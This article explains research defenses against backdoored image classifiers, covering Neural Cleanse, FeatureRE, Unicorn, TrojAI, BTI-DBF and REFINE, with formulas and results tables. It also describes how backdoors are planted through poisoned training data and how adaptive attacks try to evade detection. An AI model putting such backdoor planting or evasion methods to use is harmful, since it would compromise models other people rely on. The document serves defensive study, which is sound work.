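# Yiming Li's defenses for backdoored models: BTI-DBF, REFINE and the Neural Cleanse approach

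## Backdoored models and how Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. The model performs as its users expect on ordinary inputs, but when an input has a particular pattern or change, called the trigger, the model gives an answthat an attacker chose beforehand. For instance, a face-recognition system might identify anyone who wears a certain sticker as the same employee.

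Backdoors mainly endanger people who use models that somebody else trained, and Yiming Li co-authored two defenses for them. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presented BTI-DBF, which first isolates a model's benign features and then recovers the trigger. *REFINE* (2025), by Yukun Chen, Li and others, disables a backdoor without recovering its trigger. Li's entry in dblp, an online computer science bibliography, is *Yiming Li 0004*, and it lists papers on both backdoor attacks and defenses, a doctorate from Tsinghua University and a post at Zhejiang University. Li later moved to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Both defenses respond to an older line of work that began with Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger by trying every class in turn.

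### Planting a backdoor, and what the defender knows

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, the class that triggered inputs should receive, then adds the trigger to some of the training images and gives those images the target label. A model trained on this data classifies clean images normally but also learns to associate the trigger with the target label. An attacker can also tamper with a finished model and post the altered copy online. A trigger works on almost any image because the attacker prepared the model for it, whereas an adversarial example is a modification computed for one image and generally fails on others.

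Researchers evaluate backdoored models by benign accuracy (BA), the share of ordinary test inputs classified correctly, and attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's target label. A good backdoor keeps both high. In the 2019 paper *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor triggered by a small white square. Its ASR was 97.40%, and its BA was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for the same model without a backdoor, so its results on a normal test set would not have raised suspicion. A defense has to bring ASR close to zero without lowering BA much.

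In this literature, the defender has the model, the computing power to run and modify it, and a small set of clean, correctly labeled samples (commonly ten per class). The defender does not have the training data and does not know the trigger, the target label, or whether the model has a backdoor. Wang and colleagues pointed out that discarding a suspect model may not be practical for a user with an uncommon task, who may have no other supplier and no data for retraining.

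Tests of defenses draw on a fairly stable set of attacks:

- BadNets puts a small fixed patch on the image.
- Blended lays a faint fixed picture over the whole image.
- WaNet bends the image slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it.
- IAD, the input-aware dynamic attack, gives each image a trigger of its own.
- The label-consistent attack (LC) leaves every poisoned training image with its correct label, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong.
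- BppAttack coarsens the color values of the image, a change known as quantization.

In WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, no single block of pixels turns up in every triggered image. Neural Cleanse assumes that one does.

### One search per class

Suppose a model sorts images into ten classes, and someone wants a single modification that makes the model classify every image as "cat". Normally, the modification would have to change a large part of each image. But if "cat" is the target label of a backdoor, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough, and attackers keep triggers small so that people overlook them. The target label should therefore require a much smaller modification than any other class.

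Neural Cleanse measures that price. For a candidate class $y_t$ it solves

$$\min_{m,\,t}\; L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot t),\; y_t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the defender's clean images $x$. Here $f$ is the model, whose weights stay fixed. The pattern $t$ is an image of the same size as $x$, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position: at 0 the original pixel stays, at 1 the pattern replaces it, and in between the two mix ($\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel). The loss $L$ is small when the model puts the altered images in class $y_t$. The term $|m|$ adds up the mask values, so it comes to roughly the area painted over, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that area counts. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the run so that the pattern always flipped more than 99% of the clean images. Because the mask values vary continuously, ordinary gradient descent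 can shrink the mask bit by bit.

Reconstructing an unknown trigger in this way, from nothing but the model and some clean samples, goes by the name of trigger inversion. The search always returns something, even for a clean model, since enough paint will turn any picture into a cat. The evidence lies in the comparison between classes. Take ten classes whose masks come out at these sizes:

12, 85, 90, 95, 98, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115

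The median mask size is 99. The distances from it are 1, 1, 1, 4, 6, 9, 11, 14, 16 and 87, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 7.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, and gets about 11.1. The class with mask size 12 is 87 below the median, so its anomaly index is 87 / 11.1, or about 7.8. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, which under the bell-curve assumption means a better than 95% chance that the class is an outlier. Every other class in the example has an index below 1.5, whether its mask is smaller or larger than the median.

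The medians matter here because an outlier distorts them less than it distorts a mean and standard deviation. With a mean and standard deviation, the small mask would lower the mean to 91 and raise the standard deviation to about 28, so the same class would score only 2.9. The distortion gets worse with two or three backdoored classes.

Neural Cleanse did well in its developers' tests on six backdoored models. They made four with BadNets, and the other two came from another group's attack, which designs its trigger around particular neurons. All six scored above 3, and all their clean counterparts scored below 2. In the four BadNets models, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the real trigger. The test also flagged some classes wrongly. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, it flagged the target class and 23 classes that were not targets. Still, the method is hard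 to improve on for small patches, because it gives the defender a suspect class and a picture of the recovered pattern without any guess about the trigger's shape, color or position.

### From a recovered trigger to a repaired model

Xu and colleagues describe two main uses for a recovered trigger. The defender can fine-tune the model on triggered images with their true labels, or remove trigger patterns from incoming inputs. Neural Cleanse tested the first method, which it called unlearning. It took a tenth of the original training data (all of it for PubFig, a small set of celebrity faces), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained the model for one pass. For comparison, it repeated the training with clean images only.

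| Model | BA before → after unlearning | ASR before → after unlearning | ASR after clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 98.54% → 97.69% | 99.90% → 0.57% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 96.51% → 92.91% | 97.40% → 0.14% | 95.69% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.50% → 97.90% | 97.20% → 6.70% | 95.10% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 95.69% → 97.38% | 97.03% → 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 70.80% → 79.20% | 99.90% → 3.70% | 10.91% |
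| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 71.40% → 78.80% | 97.60% → 0.00% | 0.00% |

The last column shows that further training on clean images barely weakened the backdoor in the four BadNets models, so the repair can be attributed to the recovered trigger. In the two models from the other attack, this training accounted for most or all of the repair, so their low ASR is little evidence of how well the inversion worked.

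Wang and colleagues also tried pruning, which switches off the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. On the traffic-sign model, removing about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought ASR to nearly zero and lowered BA by 5 points. On Trojan Square, pruning reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The search had found a far smaller pattern, in a different part of the image, that also set off the backdoor. A defender, who has only the recovered trigger to test with, would have concluded that the repair had mostly worked.

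### The price of scanning, and the fixed patch

Neural Cleanse runs one optimization per class. For the model with 1,283 faces, this took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all, on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card. For larger models, the authors estimated that a full scan could take up to 17 days. The target label usually stands out after a few steps, so a short first pass can discard most classes, which cut the time for the face model from 5.2 hours to 1.3. The running time still grows with the number of classes, and a defender who wants to rule out backdoors that affect only some source classes has to search over pairs of source and target classes.

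The other weakness is that the formula uses one mask and one pattern for all images. On 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs, the test missed even plain white squares if they were larger than 14 by 14, because their masks were no smaller than those of clean classes. It also became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor, because small masks were no longer unusual. When nine triggers led to the same label, one run found and removed only one of them, though three rounds of search and repair brought all nine below 5% ASR. A defender can work around some of these failures, but no choice of $m$ and $t$ can describe a trigger that warps the image.

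In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) responded by moving the search into feature space, the numbers a network computes just before its final classification layers. They had noticed that the features tied to a backdoor take nearly the same values whatever the image shows, even when the trigger looks different in every image. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for a mask and pattern over these features while training a small image-to-image network to act as the trigger, whose output must stay close to the original image. FeatureRE flags a class when the recovered features force the target label more than 80% of the time.

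As one would expect, FeatureRE's gain was large against the IAD attack. On sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, four earlier inversion methods classified between 50% and 58% of the models correctly, where guessing would get 50%. FeatureRE reached 95%. It also reached 98% on BadNets, where the earlier methods were already good. In the same paper, an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense, trained the model to entangle backdoor features with benign ones. This reduced detection accuracy to 65%. It also lowered the model's BA by 7 points, which might lead a buyer to choose another model, but some attackers could accept that loss.

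Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, took a more general route. If a trigger is not a patch in pixels, perhaps it is a patch in some other description of the image, such as its colors after a filter or its geometry after a warp. Unicorn therefore writes a triggered image as

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big)$$

where $\phi$ translates the image into that other description and $\phi^{-1}$ translates it back. With $\phi$ doing nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula again. Unicorn does not know the right $\phi$ in advance, so it trains two neural networks to stand in for $\phi$ and its inverse while it searches for $m$ and $t$.

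The same 2023 paper most clearly measures how much Neural Cleanse loses by assuming a fixed patch. On a CIFAR-10 model, triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse forced the target label 92.40% of the time when the real trigger was a patch, 61.90% for WaNet and 55.83% for BppAttack. Unicorn's triggers exceeded 99% on all three. A high figure means that the search found a change that works, but not necessarily the attacker's trigger. Both successors still scan the classes, with Unicorn inverting a trigger for every label and FeatureRE's published algorithm looping over pairs of source and target classes. Each pass now trains neural networks as well as a mask, so the scan presumably takes more computation per class.

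### Trigger inversion in the TrojAI competitions

Most of these numbers come from people testing their own methods on models they built. TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested methods more strictly in a series of competition rounds, where teams had to tell backdoored models from clean ones on hidden test sets. In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call inversion arguably the most successful approach in those rounds. Inversion methods met the program's standard for acceptable performance in more than half of the rounds.

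The count slightly overstates inversion's success. The results for 17 rounds include two perfect scores on game-playing agents, but the detector there examined how the agents' outputs respond to small input changes and, according to the report, did not explicitly invert a trigger. In a round on language models, one of the two perfect scores went to a method that reconstructs the attacker's target output but not the trigger. The five image-classification rounds are closer to the setting of Li's defenses. Detectors there were scored by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The best inversion result in each round was between 0.86 and 0.93. Skill also mattered, since in February 2021 one team's inversion method scored 0.93 and another's 0.61 on the same task.

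Reese and colleagues acknowledge that inversion takes a lot of computing and careful tuning. In one object-detection round, where a model has to find and name several things in a picture, existing scanners including Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours per model against a time limit of ten minutes. K-Arm, a method from one of the teams, keeps reallocating effort to whichever class looks most promising, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that work through all classes. Several triggers for one label remain a difficulty, as they were in 2019. Reese and colleagues also consider removal a separate, unsolved problem, because a defender who has found and treated a backdoor cannot be certain that the model is clean.

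Triggers that resemble benign data are harder to handle. An attacker can choose a trigger that blends into the ordinary patterns of the data, so that inversion finds nothing unusual. A model trained without any attack can also learn shortcuts, strong natural features that move images from one class to another, and a search for small masks finds these as readily as planted triggers. Ex-Ray, a filter from the same team as K-Arm, checks whether a recovered trigger merely reproduces the natural difference between two classes, and discards it if so. Adding that check raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

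## BTI-DBF: isolating benign features first, then recovering the trigger

Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and Unicorn all begin by modeling the backdoor, the part of the model the defender knows least about. Xu and colleagues blame this starting point for the older methods' slowness and the poor quality of the triggers they recover. The defender does have clean images with correct labels, which provide evidence about the model's benign features. BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features) therefore identifies the features the model needs to classify clean images and treats the rest as suspect.

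The idea came partly from a method for cleaning datasets. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained a model on a suspect dataset together with a heavily weighted batch of deliberately mislabeled clean images. The wrong labels kept the model from learning what ordinary images look like but left the link between trigger and target label intact, so the images the model still fitted were mostly poisoned. BTI-DBF also uses clean data to separate the benign features, but it works on an already trained model and needs no poisoned samples.

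### The feature mask

Split the model into two parts: $g$, the convolutional layers, which turn an image $x$ into features, and $h$, the final layers, which turn features into class scores. The feature mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each feature (Neural Cleanse had one for each pixel), and a value near 1 marks the feature as benign. BTI-DBF looks for the mask that solves

$$\min_{m}\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(h(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big)-L\big(h(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

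over the defender's clean images $x$ and their true labels $y$. The loss $L$ works as it does in Neural Cleanse, so the objective falls when the model can classify clean images from the features that the mask keeps, and it falls further when the model gets the same images wrong using only the features that the mask leaves out.

Suppose a model has two classes, cat and airplane, and three features. The cat score equals feature 1, the airplane score is 5 times feature 2, and the model ignores feature 3. The attacker's trigger raises feature 2. A clean photo of a cat has features (4, 0.2, 0.1), so its cat score is 4 and its airplane score is 1.

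With the mask (1, 0, 0), the kept features give scores of 4 for cat and 0 for airplane, for a loss of about 0.018. The leftover features give 0 for cat and 1 for airplane, so the model wrongly predicts airplane, with a loss of about 1.313. The objective is the first loss minus the second, about −1.30. The mask (1, 1, 1) treats every feature as benign, and the loss on the kept features is about 0.049. No features are left over, so both scores are 0 and the loss is about 0.693. The objective is then about −0.64, so minimizing it correctly selects the first mask.

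The method prefers one mask to the other only because clean cats activate feature 2 at 0.2. If that activation were exactly zero, the two masks would tie, because the leftover features would never point to a wrong answer. The method therefore needs clean images to activate the backdoor features at least a little.

Xu and colleagues count it as an advantage that BTI-DBF doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand what share of the features is benign. Unlike FeatureRE, by Wang and colleagues, it puts no upper bound on the size of the mask. But a different research group, Xu, Liu and colleagues, found in *BAN* (2024) that without this bound the mask can drift toward all ones, and that BTI-DBF then misses some simple backdoors. The objective also uses a single mask for all classes, although cats and trucks, for example, are presumably identified by different features. The detector in *Improving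 the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) borrows the objective but fits a separate mask for each class.

### The generator

Once it has the mask, BTI-DBF trains a backdoor generator $G$, a neural network that takes a clean image and returns a triggered version of it:

$$\min_{G}\sum_{x}\Big(\big\|(g(x)-g(G(x)))\odot m\big\|-\big\|(g(x)-g(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\|\Big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|x-G(x)\|\le\tau$$

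The first term keeps the benign features where they were, the second pushes the other features as far away as possible, and $\tau$ limits how much the image may change. In the toy model, raising feature 2 from 0.2 to 2 gives an airplane score of 10, so the model classifies the cat as an airplane, and the objective is −1.8. Lowering feature 1 from 4 to 0.5 also changes the prediction to "airplane", but the objective is +3.5. The generator therefore learns to use the backdoor. However, raising feature 3 by 1.8 would also give −1.8 without changing the prediction, so a generator can do well on this objective without producing a working trigger.

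The formula doesn't refer to any class, so one mask and one generator are enough however many classes the model has, which saves time. The defender finds the target label afterwards by running the generated images through the model and taking the most common prediction. Because $G$ is a U-Net, a standard network for turning one image into another, it can change each image differently. This lets it imitate triggers like those of WaNet and IAD, which no fixed patch can represent.

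The threshold $\tau$ is all that remains of the old assumptions about the trigger. During training, if an image has changed by more than $\tau$, the next update only pulls it back toward the original. Otherwise the update follows the formula. Xu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.3 and got their best results between 0.2 and 0.3. They advise defenders to choose it according to their needs or their knowledge of likely attacks, but this is hard to do for a defender who does not know whether there has been an attack.

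### Repairing the model or cleaning its inputs

BTI-DBF (U), where U stands for unlearning, repairs the model by changing its weights so that the backdoor stops working. It fine-tunes the model on clean images and the generator's triggered versions of them, all with their true labels. Neural Cleanse did much the same with its stamped images, but BTI-DBF (U) adds a loss term that pulls the features of each triggered image toward those of its clean original.

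BTI-DBF (P) uses input purification, which alters each input before it reaches the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. It trains a second generator, the purifier, to undo the first. Given a triggered image, the purifier should produce an image that gets the true label and resembles the clean original in both features and appearance. A matching set of loss terms trains the purifier to leave clean images mostly unchanged. In a test on BadNets, removing those terms lowered BA sharply, probably because the purifier could then distort the whole image. Defenders can also use the purifier to detect triggered inputs, by checking whether the model's prediction changes after purification. On CIFAR-10, this check caught between 89% and 99% of triggered images, depending on the attack, and more than 91% of the images it flagged had a trigger.

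Both defenses run for five rounds, each with a new inversion. In BTI-DBF (U), the mask starts again from zero and the generator trains against the partly repaired model, so it finds whatever remains of the backdoor. In BTI-DBF (P), the model never changes. From the second round on, the generator learns triggers that survive the current purifier, and the purifier then learns to remove them.

### Inversion results

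Xu and colleagues ran their main tests on ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier, using CIFAR-10, GTSRB, and 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection. The defender had 5% of the training data, clean and correctly labeled. On CIFAR-10 that means 2,500 images, about 250 per class instead of the usual ten. They also tried 1% and called those results promising.

They judged inversion by two measures. Feature distance (FD) is the distance in feature space between the reconstructed triggered images and the attacker's real ones. Detection success rate (DSR) is the share of trials in which inversion identifies the target label. For each attack, they trained ten models with different target labels and ran every method five times on each, for 50 trials per method. Guessing would give a DSR of 10%. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, along with the lowest FD that any of five older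 methods reached.

| Attack | DSR, Neural Cleanse | DSR, FeatureRE | DSR, Unicorn | DSR, BTI-DBF | Lowest FD, older methods | FD, BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 8.20 | 7.81 |
| Blended | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% | 2.19 | 1.79 |
| WaNet | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| IAD | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| LC | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
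| BppAttack | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% | 11.75 | 6.38 |

BTI-DBF's advantage is almost entirely on WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, the attacks without a fixed patch, where Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing. On BadNets, BTI-DBF came only about 5% closer to the real trigger than Neural Cleanse did. The paper points out that BTI-DBF's FD on BadNets was nearly ten times smaller than that of Pixel, an inversion method that works without a mask, but Pixel had the worst FD of all the methods on that attack.

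BTI-DBF took about 60 seconds. It was more than 20 times faster than Unicorn and more than three times faster than Pixel, the quickest of the older methods.

An ICLR 2024 reviewer thought Unicorn's numbers were suspiciously low compared with those in the Unicorn paper. Xu and colleagues replied in *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)* that DSR measures something else. This is a fair reply, since a trigger may force its label almost every time even if that label isn't the attacker's. FeatureRE's 22% on IAD is harder to reconcile with the 95% detection accuracy its developers reported, though differences in settings may explain some of the discrepancy. Every model in these trials had a backdoor, so the DSR results don't measure false alarms on clean models.

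On GTSRB and ImageNet, BTI-DBF's DSR stayed between 94% and 100%. The paper says that BTI-DBF again performed best, but this is not quite right for FD. On ImageNet, Pixel came closer to the real trigger than BTI-DBF did for BadNets (an FD of 0.07 against 0.24) and Blended (0.15 against 0.33), and other methods had a lower FD than BTI-DBF in a few more cases.

### Repair and purification results

The strongest competitor among the repair methods was I-BAU, which repeatedly searches for small image changes that mislead the model and trains the model to resist them. It does not recover the attacker's trigger. Each cell below gives BA, then ASR, in percent.

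| Dataset and attack | No defense | I-BAU | BTI-DBF (U) | BTI-DBF (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 92.82 / 99.88 | 90.67 / 1.33 | 92.00 / 1.36 | 90.28 / 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 93.08 / 97.31 | 88.57 / 0.56 | 91.60 / 7.92 | 89.13 / 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.53 / 99.59 | 90.66 / 2.88 | 90.82 / 0.94 | 89.14 / 1.60 |
| CIFAR-10, IAD | 94.07 / 99.41 | 91.11 / 9.63 | 91.91 / 1.22 | 90.21 / 3.73 |
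| CIFAR-10, BppAttack | 93.88 / 99.99 | 88.35 / 3.97 | 90.98 / 5.02 | 89.39 / 2.52 |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 73.23 / 99.98 | 71.59 / 98.91 | 70.49 / 7.62 | 68.63 / 7.90 |
| ImageNet, Blended | 72.38 / 99.99 | 53.47 / 98.41 | 71.11 / 5.42 | 68.87 / 1.41 |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 74.44 / 99.85 | 72.87 / 95.94 | 70.35 / 3.38 | 69.36 / 0.14 |
| ImageNet, IAD | 73.76 / 99.76 | 54.61 / 15.22 | 69.93 / 5.52 | 69.52 / 9.40 |
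| ImageNet, BppAttack | 63.33 / 99.83 | 58.92 / 96.09 | 60.69 / 8.58 | 59.99 / 6.27 |

Both versions of BTI-DBF brought ASR below 10% in every case, and BTI-DBF (U) brought it to 0.38% or lower on GTSRB. BA fell by less than 5 points with BTI-DBF (U) and by less than 6 with BTI-DBF (P). I-BAU did better than BTI-DBF (U) in several CIFAR-10 and GTSRB cases, most clearly on Blended, where it also lowered BA by 3 more points. However, I-BAU failed against all five attacks on ImageNet. A 10% threshold is lenient, though, since at an ASR of 8.58% about one triggered image in twelve still works.

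The older purification methods did much worse than BTI-DBF (P). Februus, which paints over suspicious regions, cut BA on the ImageNet BadNets model from 73% to 34%. ShrinkPad, which shrinks and pads each image, left WaNet's ASR above 95% on all three datasets.

The paper reports inconsistent results for the label-consistent attack (LC). In the main results, the ASR is 4.51% for BTI-DBF (U) and 1.11% for BTI-DBF (P). The ablation tables reverse the order, with 1.11% for BTI-DBF (U) and 4.15% for BTI-DBF (P). Both defenses stay under 10% either way, so the error does not affect the conclusion.

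Xu and colleagues also tested the defense against BadNets and WaNet on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, where BA dropped by less than 3 points and ASR ended below 5%. On CIFAR-10, ASR ended below 6% against all-to-all attacks, which shift every class to the next one.

### How much of the repair comes from the recovered trigger?

A reviewer questioned whether accurate inversion matters for repair. If the trigger is a 3-by-3 yellow square, the reviewer argued, then training on yellow squares of many shapes and sizes should remove the backdoor more thoroughly than training on the exact square. Xu and colleagues replied that older methods often fail to identify even the target class, and that unlearning is unreliable when that happens.

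The paper's ablations, which test the method with one component removed, partly support both sides. Separating out the benign features clearly helps. Without the feature mask, the generator pushes all features away from their clean values. DSR on CIFAR-10 then fell to between 22% and 68%, and BTI-DBF (U) left an ASR of 84.44% on BppAttack.

But a single inversion was not enough to repair a model. When Xu and colleagues removed the alternation and inverted only once, BTI-DBF (U) left ASR at 31.79% on Blended and 42.31% on BppAttack, compared with 7.92% and 5.02% after five rounds. Inversion identified the target label in at least 98% of trials for both attacks. Identifying the label is evidently much easier than recovering enough of the trigger to remove the backdoor, and the repeated rounds partly make up for this. I-BAU's good results on the two smaller datasets suggest that a repair can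 succeed without the real trigger, though its failure on ImageNet suggests that this gets harder with larger images and more classes.

BTI-DBF's results also depend on which layer supplies the features. The default is the last convolutional layer, the 17th in ResNet-18. On IAD, DSR fell from 100% with that layer to 16% with the 15th and 8% with the 13th, while on BadNets it stayed at 94% or higher for every layer tested. Xu and colleagues think a network needs more layers to memorize a complicated trigger. On three other architectures, DSR was between 88% and 100%, nearly as good as on ResNet-18.

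### Attacks aimed at the separation of features

BTI-DBF depends on benign and backdoor features being separable, and an attacker who knows this can try to mix them. Xu and colleagues tested two such adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. Adap-Blended gives some of the triggered training images their correct labels, which brings triggered and clean images closer together in feature space. BTI-DBF (U) reduced its ASR from 81.46% to 1.85%, and BTI-DBF (P) reduced it to 4.84%. For Adaptive BadNets, they computed the feature mask themselves, then fine-tuned the backdoored model until the suspect features could also classify clean images correctly. BTI-DBF (U) reduced the ASR from 99.98% to 0.78%, and BTI-DBF (P) reduced it to 5.32%.

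Adaptive BadNets is a weaker test than it looks because the attacker computes the mask once and trains against it, while the defender computes new masks on the altered model five times. An attacker who kept updating the mask during training would be harder to stop.

Reviewers proposed further cases, and one expected the separation to fail for compact models and for triggers that cover the whole image, such as a faint chessboard pattern. Xu and colleagues replied that their method separates features, not pixels, and that a mask with values between 0 and 1 can handle features that serve both benign and backdoor purposes. BTI-DBF (U) reduced ASR from 100% to zero on the chessboard trigger and from 97.10% to 1.88% on the composite attack, which builds its trigger out of ordinary benign features. It also reduced ASR from 100% to 0.86% on a BadNets patch of 15 by 15 pixels, which covers more than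 a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image.

The largest loss of BA came with a natural backdoor, where the trigger is something that already occurs in the photographs. On MeGlass, a set of 47,917 face photos of 1,710 people, BTI-DBF (U) reduced ASR from 99.96% to 2.86% but lowered BA from 82.53% to 73.92%, a loss of 8.6 points. BTI-DBF (P) lost 7 points. The paper still calls this highly effective. Part of the loss may come from the shortage of clean data, since 5% of the training set is about one photo per person. A natural trigger may also share more features with ordinary faces than an artificial one does, in which case removing it would lower BA however many photos the defender had.

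Xu and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. The method needs clean local samples and access to the model's weights and internal features, so someone who can only query the model cannot use it. A defender who has a suspect dataset instead of a suspect model must first train a model on it, which takes time and computing power. In their ethics statement, Xu and colleagues recommend trusted sources or other defenses in such cases, and warn that people "should not be too optimistic about eliminating backdoor threats."

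## REFINE: disabling a backdoor without recovering its trigger

BTI-DBF (P) cleans an image well only if its generator has learned something close to the attacker's trigger. In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao, Li and colleagues propose a defense that does not depend on this. Like BTI-DBF (P), it alters the inputs rather than the model. They begin by arguing that two existing ways of altering the image both have problems.

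The simpler way is to disturb every image and hope that the trigger breaks. ShrinkPad and BDMAE both do this. BDMAE hides parts of the image and fills them in with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct missing regions. When Chen and colleagues applied both methods to a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor and gradually increased the strength of the change, ASR and BA both fell. The methods change images without good information about which features belong to the backdoor, so a change strong enough to break the trigger also damages features the model needs to recognize the object.

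Trigger inversion would supply that information if it found the right trigger. On a Blended backdoor, BTI-DBF recovered a pattern that looked quite different from the real trigger, and the purifier cleaned the images poorly. Inversion can also produce a "pseudo-trigger", a change that exploits a natural weakness of the model. A purifier trained against a pseudo-trigger may damage the image and leave the real trigger in place.

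Chen and colleagues blame the conflict between ASR and BA on the fixed meaning of the model's outputs. If the output "dog" has to mean dog, an altered photo of a dog must still look like a dog to the model. This limits how much the photo can be altered, and many triggers survive the alterations that are allowed.

### Rewriting the image and renaming the classes

REFINE lifts the limit through model reprogramming, which reuses a fixed model by transforming its inputs and relabeling its outputs. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes the two added stages as wrappers around an unchanged classifier. People normally use the technique to give a model a new task. In the example in *ReproMIA* (2026), a network trained on ImageNet photographs becomes a classifier of handwritten digits. REFINE keeps the old task and changes only the route to the answer:

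$$y=M(F(T(x)))$$

$T$ is a U-Net, like BTI-DBF's generator, and rewrites the whole image. $F$ is the suspect model, which stays unchanged. $M$ is a fixed permutation of the class labels that the defender draws at random before training, and no class keeps its own label.

Chen and colleagues give one such permutation for CIFAR-10. It changes the model's output "truck" to "dog", "airplane" to "cat", "dog" to "bird", and so on through the ten classes. For the final answer to be right on a photo of a dog, the U-Net has to turn the photo into an image that the model classifies as "truck", which the permutation then changes to "dog". The rewritten image doesn't look like a truck or anything else to a person, although rewritten images of the same class resemble one another.

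If an attacker whose target label is "airplane" adds the trigger to the same photo, the undefended model outputs "airplane". With REFINE, the U-Net changes the trigger along with the rest of the photo. If this destroys the trigger, the model outputs "truck" again and the user still gets "dog".

Ordinary reprogramming would leave a trigger in the image more or less intact. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) says the common methods put a trained noise pattern around the image or over it. When Chen and colleagues tried the traditional method as a defense, BA fell from over 91% to about 75%, and WaNet's ASR was still 25.76%. In the same test, REFINE kept BA above 90% and reduced WaNet's ASR to 1.93%.

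### Training on the model's own answers

The defender trains only the U-Net. Training requires clean images but no labels, because the backdoored model's prediction for each image, made without REFINE, serves as a pseudo-label. The images must be free of triggers, or the attacker's target label would end up among the pseudo-labels.

Training minimizes $L_{ce}+\lambda L_{sup}$. The cross-entropy loss $L_{ce}$ is the average of $-\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the whole chain assigns to image $i$'s pseudo-label. If the model assigns the rewritten dog a 90% probability of being a truck, the loss for that image is about 0.11, compared with about 2.30 at 10%.

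The second term is a supervised contrastive loss:

$$L_{sup}=\sum_i\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(\tilde x_i\cdot\tilde x_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\ne i}\exp(\tilde x_i\cdot\tilde x_a/\tau)}$$

For each rewritten image $\tilde x_i$, the set $P(i)$ contains the other images in the batch with the same pseudo-label. The dot product is large when two rewritten images resemble each other pixel by pixel, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss therefore falls when images of the same class become more alike and images of different classes become less alike. The weight $\lambda$ has little effect. On BadNets, values from 0.2 to 1 all gave a BA of about 91% and an ASR below 1.3%.

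### Theorem 1 and its gaps

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for large changes. Their Theorem 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F(x)-F(\tilde x)\|_2\le 2\alpha\sqrt K\;W_1(\mu,\tilde\mu)$$

The left side is the average change in the model's $K$ class probabilities when an image $x$ becomes $\tilde x=T(x)$. On the right, $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$ are the distributions of the model's features before and after the change, where the features here are the class scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. The Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to produce the other. The factor $\alpha$ is the largest value of $\Phi(\tilde x\,|\,x)/\Phi(\tilde x)$, a ratio that measures how much more likely a particular rewritten image is when the original is known.

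The REFINE paper applies the theorem to triggered images. If a defense hardly shifts the features, the output can hardly change, so the model still gives the attacker's label. The paper concludes that a defense should shift the features a lot, and that REFINE can do so because it also changes the labels.

The conclusion does not follow, because the theorem gives only an upper bound. A larger distance allows a larger change in the output but doesn't guarantee one. For example, a transformation that doubled every class score would shift the features a lot and leave every predicted label the same.

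$\alpha$ is also a problem, because a trained U-Net is deterministic and the original image therefore determines the rewritten one. If images vary continuously, the conditional density is an infinitely tall spike, so $\alpha$ is infinite and the bound is uninformative. Treating the images as a finite set helps only a little. With 10,000 equally likely images whose rewritten versions all differ, $\alpha$ is 10,000, and for ten classes the bound is about 63,000 times $W_1$, while the left side can never exceed 1.42.

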